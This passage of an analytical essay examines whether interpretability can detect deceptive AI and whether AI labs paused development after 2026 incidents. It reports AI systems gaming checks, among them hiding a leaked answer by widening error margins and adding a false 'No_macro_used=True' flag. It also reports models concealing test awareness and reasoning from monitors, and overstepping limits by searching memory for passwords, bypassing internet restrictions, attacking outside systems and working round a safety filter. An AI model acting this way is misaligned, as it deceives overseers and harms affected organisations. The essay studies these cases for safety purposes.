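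Nanda points out in his commentary that the lens finds variables, not algorithms. It can show that a model has represented "spider" and then "8", but not how the model gets from one to the other. The variables may be enough to catch a model in the middle of a harmful plan. Predicting what it will do in an untested situation also requires knowing the algorithm, which is much closer to the ambitious aim. Competing developers have good reason to take the useful tools first, because they can have them this year. They may still need the fuller understanding before they can safely build something much more capable than the models they have studied.

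## How reliably interpretability finds dangerous behaviour

A company that scans its model and finds nothing wrong needs to know how often its tools miss a problem. Researchers can measure that only when they already know what is wrong with a model, so some have deliberately built faulty models and asked others to find the fault.

### An audit with a known answer

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known experiment of this kind and published it in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model the hidden aim of getting high scores from its reward model, the program that rates a chatbot's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about errors that reward models make, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of those errors. It also exploited errors it had only read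 about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just how to exploit particular errors.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three that had its weights and training data found the aim. The fourth, which could only send it prompts and read the answers, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to expose the aim, and searches of the training data. Amodei claims only that some of them "productively applied interpretability tools".

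The result suggests that auditors need more than conversations with a model. It is much weaker evidence that they need interpretability, because the teams with the weights also had the training data, which included documents describing the errors the model was exploiting. With only four attempts, three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 19% and 99%, and every team examined the same model.

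Planting a flaw in a model lets researchers compare auditing tools fairly, because they know the right answer. If auditors miss the flaw, that is a bad sign, since natural flaws are probably harder to find. Success is weaker evidence, because a natural flaw might grow out of thousands of unrelated training tasks, with no document that describes it. Auditors in an experiment also have good reason to expect a flaw, and if every model they examine has one, the experiment can't measure how often they would wrongly report a flaw in a sound model.

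Later planted flaws have been hard to find too, even for auditors with natural language autoencoders.

### Models that recognise a test

System cards, the reports that companies publish with each major model, provide evidence about flaws that nobody planted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a long investigation of the model's internals, partly to find out how often the model recognised a test without saying so.

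Anthropic put the model through simulated scenarios and used a tool to describe its activations in words just before each reply. The descriptions showed signs of test awareness in 7.6% of replies, ambiguous signs in 9.4% and none in 83%. In most of the 7.6%, the model wrote nothing about a test. About 29% of transcripts showed unspoken awareness. In a sample of Anthropic's own everyday use, the tool found signs in seven of about 2,700 replies, or 0.3%. The difference may be partly because everyday coding is less dramatic than the test scenarios and so arouses less suspicion.

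In one scenario, a user of an invented dark-web marketplace asked the model to help buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, citing serious concerns about nuclear proliferation. The descriptions of its activations described the exchange as a safety evaluation. The transcript doesn't show whether it would have refused as firmly in real life.

Anthropic tried to settle this by steering an earlier version of the model. Its researchers weakened three directions in the model's activations, which represented recognising a test, being sensitive to monitoring, and behaving differently when watched. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model became more willing to help users with harmful requests. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with these directions weakened, the model misbehaved less than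 an unaltered Claude Opus 4.6.

This is probably the most valuable use of internal evidence in a system card so far. Without it, Anthropic would not have known how much the model's good test results depended on its suspicion that it was being tested. However, the researchers could steer the model only gently before its writing became strange, so some awareness may have remained. They also built a separate probe for test awareness, but it was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbal descriptions.

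The problem seems to be getting worse. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so. He did not think this was distorting the results much yet, but predicted that later models would recognise tests better and mention it less.

### Accidents, cover-ups and ambiguous readings

Evidence from inside a model can also help to establish whether it meant to do something. For example, Anthropic told an early version of Mythos Preview not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. The model wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, so it probably found the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and avoiding suspicion became active. The model submitted the leaked figure and widened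 its stated margin of error to make the result look less suspicious.

The cover-up was also visible in the model's written reasoning, where it planned a margin that was "tight but not implausibly tight". So an ordinary reader could have caught the deception, but only the internal evidence suggested that it began innocently.

In another case, the model had to complete a task without using macros, which are small programs that automate steps. It used macros anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code, giving no reason in writing. According to descriptions of its activations, the line was meant to mislead an automated checker. Anthropic did not test whether those activations caused the model to write the line.

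Other readings are harder to interpret. When a safety filter blocked a risky command, the model planned a way round the filter, and features for secrecy and breaking policy became active. But the verbal descriptions suggested that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Steering experiments on destructive actions were similarly ambiguous. Strengthening a feature for breaking rules sometimes made such an action more likely and sometimes made the model more cautious, presumably by drawing its attention to the rule. An alarm triggered by such a feature would therefore flag some models that were about to behave well.

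*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises Anthropic for using Claude models to evaluate other Claude models, since the models may agree only because they share assumptions. This concern also applies to the internal evidence on Mythos Preview, because Anthropic trained an earlier version of the same model to describe the activations and used Claude to sort the episodes that its monitoring flagged. Outsiders can't easily check any of this because they don't have the weights.

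### What the investigation missed

Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before letting its staff use a model widely. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February 2026. Early versions then searched computer memory for passwords they were not supposed to have, posted internal material publicly, and shut down other people's experiments. Anthropic admits it did not know how risky these versions were when it first deployed them. Its automated tests could not imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the trouble occurred.

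The most informative internal analyses came after the model had already done something wrong, so researchers knew which transcripts to examine. Using interpretability to diagnose a known incident is valuable, but much easier than finding a danger before anyone has seen it.

Anthropic also tried something closer to detection, sampling transcripts from training and flagging any in which a feature for something like deception or unsafe behaviour was in the top 1% of its activity. Software grouped the flagged transcripts, and people reviewed the most worrying groups. In one group, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as it planned this. The result was harmless, but rewarding this workaround might have taught the model to ignore restrictions that it represented as moral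 ones.

This method found episodes that nobody had complained about, and Anthropic sometimes corrected the training as a result. However, it relied mostly on concepts that researchers had listed in advance, and Anthropic does not report how many bad episodes the method missed.

### Whether internal evidence changed a release

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public largely because of its hacking ability. Evidence from the model's internals made Anthropic more confident in its other tests, since it judged that a 29% rate of unspoken test awareness was low enough for those tests to remain informative. That judgement is debatable, because a model could deceive its developers by recognising only the tests that mattered.

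Later system cards show a similar pattern. Anthropic again found internal signs that Claude Mythos 5 recognised its reckless actions as transgressions while it carried them out. The company still released the next version, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and its more restricted twin, Fable 5.1, raised the estimated risk of a catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic made this change because of a series of incidents during hacking evaluations, rather than because of its scans of the model's internals.

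Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 still gave the estimate as "low". Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) emphasises the model's record score on an automated audit of its behaviour, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios, now including some based on real incidents. Anthropic concedes that the audit still has limits, and outside testing did not fully make up for them. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days, but studied whether the model would speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment.

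Internal evidence has therefore affected how Anthropic trains its models and how much it trusts its tests. But when Anthropic has explained why it restricted a model or raised its estimate of the risk, it has cited capabilities and incidents.

### The case against relying on interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* in March 2025. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests that used unfamiliar jailbreaks. Simple linear probes trained directly on activations did this almost perfectly. Probes that used features from a sparse autoencoder did worse, especially on unfamiliar requests. An autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly and can lose information that a probe needs. The team decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders.

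The experiment tested whether a tool could detect a property that researchers had already defined and labelled, which is what probes are good at. It is weaker evidence about whether a tool can discover a property nobody had thought of. Anthropic still used sparse autoencoders on Mythos Preview a year later, partly to find possible explanations for a strange episode. When Anthropic had no labelled examples of real test awareness, its simple probe was the tool that performed poorly.

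In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), Nanda argued more broadly that current tools make errors, leave parts of a model unexplained, and give no way to prove that they have found everything important. A much more capable model might also be harder to interpret. He does not think any other method is highly reliable either, since a deceptive model can behave well in tests. He wants interpretability to be one of several imperfect safeguards.

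Nanda's argument directly challenges Amodei's hope for an "MRI for AI", but the challenge is mostly about the standard of proof. The Mythos Preview investigation supports Nanda so far. Interpretability tools added useful information, but Anthropic also needed evidence from the model's behaviour, its written reasoning and staff reports.

In the same month, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticised the research programme itself in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that a large model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, and that nobody should expect an explanation of its workings to be short enough for a person to understand. They point to years of effort that produced little of practical use, and to DeepMind's retreat from sparse autoencoders. They would rather study patterns of activity across many neurons, and learn to detect and change them,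 without first explaining every small mechanism.

One reply is that people can detect a particular plan without fully explaining the model, and probes already detect some properties this way. The more successful tools since then have also moved partly in the direction Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend. The J-lens and natural language autoencoders read whole activations and leave most of the mechanism unexplained. The critique is therefore persuasive against the most ambitious aim, full reverse-engineering, but much less so against using internal evidence at all.

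### Why the check has to stay independent

All of this assumes that the model has not learned to defeat the tool. If developers train a probe for deception and then penalise the model whenever the probe gives a high reading, training will favour any change that lowers the reading. The model might stop planning to deceive, or it might represent the same plan in a way the probe does not detect.

The earlier probe example shows how easily the second outcome can happen. The probe gave an activation of (2, 0.5) a probability of 92%, and increasing the second number lowers that probability. If training changes the activation to (2, 5), the probability falls to 12%. But if the rest of the model uses only the first number to carry out the plan, the plan has not changed. Real activations have thousands of numbers, so training has far more ways to lower the probability without changing the plan.

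In a hypothetical group of 100 models, ten are deceptive, and an interpretability scan catches eight of them.

| What the developers do with the eight | Models that pass | Deceptive models among them |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 92 | 2 (about 2%) |
| Train them until they pass, which makes half honest and teaches half to hide | 100 | 6 (6%) |

Training against the scan has left six deceptive models instead of ten. But a model that passes is almost three times as likely to be deceptive as it was when the developers discarded the models that failed, and the scan can no longer detect any of the six.

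In a 2025 OpenAI experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, a model cheated on coding tasks and described its plans to cheat in its written reasoning. The researchers used a second model to read this reasoning and penalised the first when it mentioned such plans. After enough training, the first model still cheated but had largely stopped writing about it.

Anthropic says it never used feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview. It did sometimes fix training problems that its feature monitoring had revealed. This use is much milder, because a person finds and corrects the cause, and the model isn't rewarded for lowering the activations. Repeated many times, these fixes would still tend to leave behind the problems that the monitoring does not detect.

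Competition probably makes companies more tempted to make the mistake of training a model to produce good interpretability readings. Finding out why a model is deceptive may take weeks, and discarding it wastes the cost of training it. Adding a penalty for bad readings might take days, and the readings would then look excellent. Customers and regulators would see those readings but have no way of knowing how the company obtained them. This is an argument from incentives, as I know of no study that compares how often companies do this under more and less competitive pressure.

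A company can also train against its own checks by accident. Anthropic disclosed an incident that may have inadvertently affected the written reasoning of Mythos Preview and other recent models. A company in a hurry has less time to notice such errors. A rule requiring companies to disclose any training against their own checks would make it easier to trust a check that finds no problem.

### Reading a model's written reasoning

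Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before they answer. Another model can read all of it, so checking it takes developers much less work than interpretability. But a model might not write down everything that affects its behaviour. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this kind of check valuable but "fragile".

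OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how quickly monitoring a model's written reasoning can become less reliable. Astra often writes less reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and leaves out more of the evidence that a monitor needs. It is also far better at controlling what it writes.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an instruction about how to write its reasoning (passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
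| Monitor caught deliberate wrong answers after the model was told to hide them | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |
| Length of maths problem, in human working time, that it solves half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

The last row comes from AISI, which warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. If the figure is roughly right, Astra can do much more thinking without writing it down.

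Most of these tests instructed Astra to misbehave or hide, so they measure what it can do, not what it tends to do. But in one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target and mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, but did not tell it to hide. Astra wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor caught fewer of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught them all. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so reading its reasoning should still expose misbehaviour on tasks that require a lot of written reasoning.

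OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or punish Astra for what its reasoning contained, yet Astra's control over its reasoning grew during training for unknown reasons. Keeping a check out of training is necessary for the check to stay reliable, but it may not be enough.

OpenAI released Astra anyway, because it behaved better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But Apollo Research found that Astra wrote about being in a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

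In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. Weakening Astra's internal representation of being in a test, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, might help to measure that effect.

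OpenAI relied on Astra's behaviour and written reasoning to assess its alignment, and was still investigating methods that monitor activations. Interpretability is becoming more necessary as written reasoning becomes a less reliable check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the results "underscore the importance" of auditing techniques that go beyond written reasoning. OpenAI has promised not to accept further losses in reliability beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it has not said what the limit is.

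### The distance to the 2027 goal

The Mythos Preview investigation shows that interpretability can already detect some of the problems that Anthropic wants it to find reliably by 2027, including a few that left no trace in the model's writing. The share of all problems it can detect is unknown, because nobody has a complete list of the problems in a real model.

Planted flaws could at least provide a minimum standard. To show with 95% confidence that auditors find at least 90% of a certain kind of flaw, researchers would need to plant about 29 and have the auditors find them all, since auditors with a 90% detection rate would do that just under 5% of the time (0.9²⁹). Marks and colleagues planted one. A convincing test would also include models without flaws, to count false alarms, and models trained to evade the tools. Even a perfect score would not show whether natural flaws are harder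 to find.

The models also keep changing while researchers study them. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and the one for Mythos 5.1 in September, and by November Mowshowitz (2026) was reviewing the next one in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Tools that work on one model may need retraining and retesting on its successor. On the public evidence, interpretability has become useful for investigating suspicious behaviour and questioning good test results, but it is still far from reliably detecting most problems.

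## Whether competing developers slow down when danger appears

In 2026 several companies' models broke into other people's computers, which showed the companies, without any help from interpretability, that the models could be dangerous. Competition did not make restraint impossible, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each stopped, delayed or withheld something even with rivals close behind, though often for only a few weeks.

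### What the companies held back

| Company and action | When | How long | Reason | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview | April | Open-ended | The model's hacking ability | OpenAI and Google later restricted access to strong models |
| OpenAI paused some training of its latest models | Announced 18 August | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run | Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July | Anthropic paused some training over its own incidents |
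| Anthropic halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training | Announced 31 August | Several weeks | Its models broke into three organisations during tests | OpenAI paused over its own incident |
| Meta delayed its Muse model | Disclosed by 15 September | Unstated | Safety and security concerns | No known response |
| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | 20 September | 11 days | An agent got round internet restrictions | Anthropic and Google announced new models |
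| OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Open-ended | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks | Google kept releasing models |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model and paused general releases | Announced 30 November | At least six weeks for training, open-ended for releases | Better security, alignment and detection of misuse | Too early to tell |

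OpenAI described its August measures in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, on models it was preparing for release. Anthropic described its own measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that it set up some hacking tests wrongly and its models attacked real targets, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

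The September pause was broader. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training of its most capable models, as well as tests and any work in which those models used tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

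OpenAI spent part of those 11 days attacking its own defences. Teams of agents broke out of their restricted environments using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services. They moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network and improved its monitoring before it restarted. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

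Outsiders have not confirmed that OpenAI's security overhaul was enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several more weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the patches.

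Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been a bigger sacrifice for OpenAI than either pause, since it had planned to release the model in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) attributes the decision to the model's behaviour in OpenAI's own tests. Much less is public about Meta's delay. Mark Zuckerberg mentioned it while arguing that the industry did not need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

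Anthropic's latest delay is unusual because no incident prompted it. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. It put more staff on security and monitoring and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

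### Whether rivals followed

No company is known to have stopped training because a rival had. During OpenAI's 11-day pause, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. Neither company waited for OpenAI, but both had presumably trained these models before the pause began, so the launches do not show that they sped up to take advantage of it.

In September, one of Google's managers said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, the development that Amodei most wants to slow. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an account hostile to Amodei's proposals.

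Restrictions on access spread much further than pauses in training. After Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, OpenAI kept Astra's full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026). Google also restricted access to Argon at first. The companies may have acted separately, because they faced similar dangers. They also give up much less by restricting access than by pausing, since they can still sell a version with the dangerous abilities blocked, use the full version themselves and train its successor.

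Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks people underestimate it.

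His evidence is his own experience, but it fits what happened in September, when Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same. A company that hosts evaluators spends some money and gives up some secrecy, but a company that pauses loses time against its rivals. The race to the top therefore seems to work best for precautions that do not affect which company is ahead.

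### What set off the pauses

Most of the pauses followed something a model had done. In one case, Hugging Face noticed it had been attacked before OpenAI did, and disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. Tests before release mattered for GPT-6.1 Astra. None of the companies cited the "smoking gun" that Amodei had hoped interpretability would supply.

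Public pressure is hard to separate from the incidents because both arrived together. The attack had been news for a month when OpenAI announced its August pause, and a senator then opened an inquiry into the breach. Anthropic's November delay came two months after Amodei had told the whole industry to slow down, so carrying on as before would have looked hypocritical. But the delay also came in the month Anthropic's shares began trading, when it was likely to worry investors, which makes it somewhat stronger evidence that a company will make a sacrifice for safety.

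Still, most of these pauses were in the companies' own interests. A company whose agents attack strangers faces lawsuits, investigations and angry customers, and OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The pauses fit Gan's model, in which racing companies respond only to the share of the danger that falls on them. They are weaker evidence about how a company would respond to a danger that would fall mostly on other people and might not appear for years.

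Engineers could also repair the faults quickly. OpenAI could close a gap in its network within 11 days and then restart with some confidence, but nobody can patch a model's goals in the same way. The nearest case to a fault in a model's goals is GPT-6.1 Astra, whose fault lay in its behaviour, and OpenAI did not say when it expected to fix it.

In 2026, an attack that injured nobody was enough to interrupt training at a leading company. This counts against the most pessimistic race models. Tan, for example, argues that even disasters would not stop a winner-takes-all race. A supporter of Tan could reply that the companies did not yet believe the winner was about to take everything.

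### Promises that competition weakened

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

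Anthropic had another reason to rewrite the policy. In June Amodei complained that rigid lists of requirements work badly, because rules that hardly matter can take up 95% of the effort while the biggest risks are not on the list. This is a fair argument for more flexible safeguards, but it does not explain why a pause should depend on how far behind a rival is. That condition makes sense only if Anthropic thought that pausing alone would give the lead to a less careful developer, which is what people who blame competition would predict.

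Anthropic nevertheless paused some of its training in the summer and delayed its next model in November. A pause of a few weeks evidently didn't require a written promise. A promise would be more useful in a long pause, when a company is losing customers and can find good reasons to restart.

Governments did not provide the missing commitment. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Twenty days later, President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. He had just agreed to hold talks on AI with China, but he did not want to slow American companies down.

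### How Amodei changed his mind

In April 2025, Amodei thought a slowdown was barely possible. In June 2026, he still warned against regulation that went beyond the dangers that had already emerged. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models.

He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He concluded from less severe incidents at other companies,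 including his own, that the problem was not limited to OpenAI.

Amodei also now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk from AI if researchers used it for alignment. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the time could hardly act in the world or deceive anyone. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but present models can teach researchers a great deal.

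His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff, which is a precedent for the first step. Anthropic committed to that step immediately and agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Rivals and legislators can now debate a figure that did not come from the company alone.

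Competition law makes the second step harder. Companies that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, and Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination need the government's support. Several companies say they want to slow down together, but they may not be free to agree to it, and the government, which could allow or require a joint slowdown, does not want to.

Amodei took up a phrase already in use. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* had called for countries to pace AI together. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested starting with the United States and expanding later. It argued that this would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on.

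Other company heads responded within days. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and that both Anthropic and xAI were seeking large sums from investors at the time. Agreeing that everyone should slow down commits a company to little if nobody has specified a pace.

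### What the White House Accord leaves free

On 29 September, the day of his vow, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of its text. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways
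- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that staff fix any problems
- have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all of this.

The first promise directly addresses the summer's break-ins, and the third resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators. But Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as voluntary, and it sets no penalties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a single way to test models. Companies could therefore choose lenient auditors, and Gan points out that they do not have to publish the results.

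The accord also sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Suppose an auditor finds that a company's agents can escape their restrictions. The company has promised to fix the problem, but it may keep training its next model meanwhile, and it decides for itself when the repair is good enough. The accord might make incidents rarer without changing companies' reason to hurry.

According to the text, it "may make sense" to turn the promises into law later, but that law would cover controls and audits, not speed. In November, Amodei went further with an outline for legislation that includes risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, as well as a limit on how quickly AI can improve itself and a broader power to pace development. According to Freedom Bunker, Argil co-founder Brivael Le Pogam objected that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not the officials who would control it. Le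 Pogam also expects that rules only large companies can afford to follow will protect those companies from new competitors. Rules aimed only at the most powerful models would limit this effect, though leading companies could still help write them.

### How much a short pause proves

The best-known part of Amodei's proposal would require a company to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. He compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for any model that advances the frontier, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Reuters sees the difference as a sign of the pressure on Anthropic from investors and rivals.

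The wait delays progress by less than its length because the older model keeps working. If the new model would do research 1.5 times as fast, the older one does in 14 days what the new one could do in just over nine, so the company loses less than five days. The rule matters more if AI begins to improve itself very quickly. If each new model depends on the one before, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, even if training takes no time. A wait of 60 to 90 days allows four to six.

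Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that self-improving AI would need six more generations to become extremely powerful. Anthropic's offer to wait 14 days per generation would then add at most 84 days. Häggström compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and wants the company to stop instead. Amodei calls the wait a first small step and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

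Amodei considers the six-week training delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The table roughly estimates the progress a company would lose by pausing, in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at the recent pace of about 14 points a year. It assumes that a pause stops all of a company's progress, which probably exaggerates the loss.

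| Length of pause | Progress missed | Compared with the gaps in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.4 points | Too little to change anyone's position |
| 6 weeks | 1.6 points | About half the 3-point gap between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic |
| 6 months | 7 points | More than twice that gap |
| 2 years | 28 points | More than three times America's 8-point lead over China |

OpenAI's September pause is very weak evidence of whether a company would stop for six months, because it barely affected OpenAI's position in the race and removed an immediate threat to the company itself. Anthropic's delay is better evidence, because losing six weeks could change the order of the leading companies. But the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk is roughly nine to seventeen times as long. No company could expect to stay near the front after stopping alone for that long, and in Gan's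 model its pause would achieve only about a quarter of what a rule for everyone would.

A year or two may not be enough either. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland, 2026). Since America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he concludes that such a slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree about whether it is possible to get China to stop and about how long the technical work will take. If Amodei is right about how long the work will take, getting China to stop matters much less.

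Short pauses have some value as preparation for longer ones. OpenAI has practised shutting down its most important work, and Anthropic has shown investors that a safety delay need not ruin the company, so both could find the next decision to pause easier. But each extra week of delay hurts a company more than the last, as rivals catch up and pass it. If Anthropic is still dissatisfied in January and Google has pulled ahead, extending the delay will be a much harder choice than starting it was.

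## How technical research and diplomacy affect each other

Amodei and Lifland disagree partly about whether anyone can get China to stop developing advanced AI. Technical research affects the answer because it can change how much danger governments see in AI and whether they can check each other's promises. Rivalry between governments also influences what researchers can share and who pays them.

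### How the talks restarted

In May 2024, American officials went to Geneva to warn a Chinese delegation about AI that nobody could control. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side treated the warning as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally see any American attempt to limit a capability as "a trap".

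The Americans also had little evidence to show the Chinese. Even a year later, Amodei thought nobody had solid real-world evidence that training could produce a deceptive, power-seeking model. The two governments did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. They could see that danger without a theory about runaway AI, and probably neither side had to give up anything it wanted.

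Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest for more than a year. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By May, officials were telling the Los Angeles Times that alarm about the model in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Mythos could break into the computer systems of banks, hospitals and governments, and officials didn't have to accept any theory about an AI's goals to worry about that.

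Mythos was probably only one of the reasons the Trump administration wanted AI talks with China. Trump and Xi were also trying to preserve a trade truce, and their three meetings in 2026 gave officials regular deadlines. But trade alone doesn't explain why the administration, which had neglected AI talks, wanted them within weeks of Mythos appearing.

Over the summer, evidence emerged of incidents closer to what the Americans had warned about in Geneva. Agents broke into Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. Officials were responding to what AI systems could do and had already done, and none of this evidence came from interpretability research.

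Warnings from people who build AI may add to the pressure. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, reposted his essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

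### What Trump and Xi agreed

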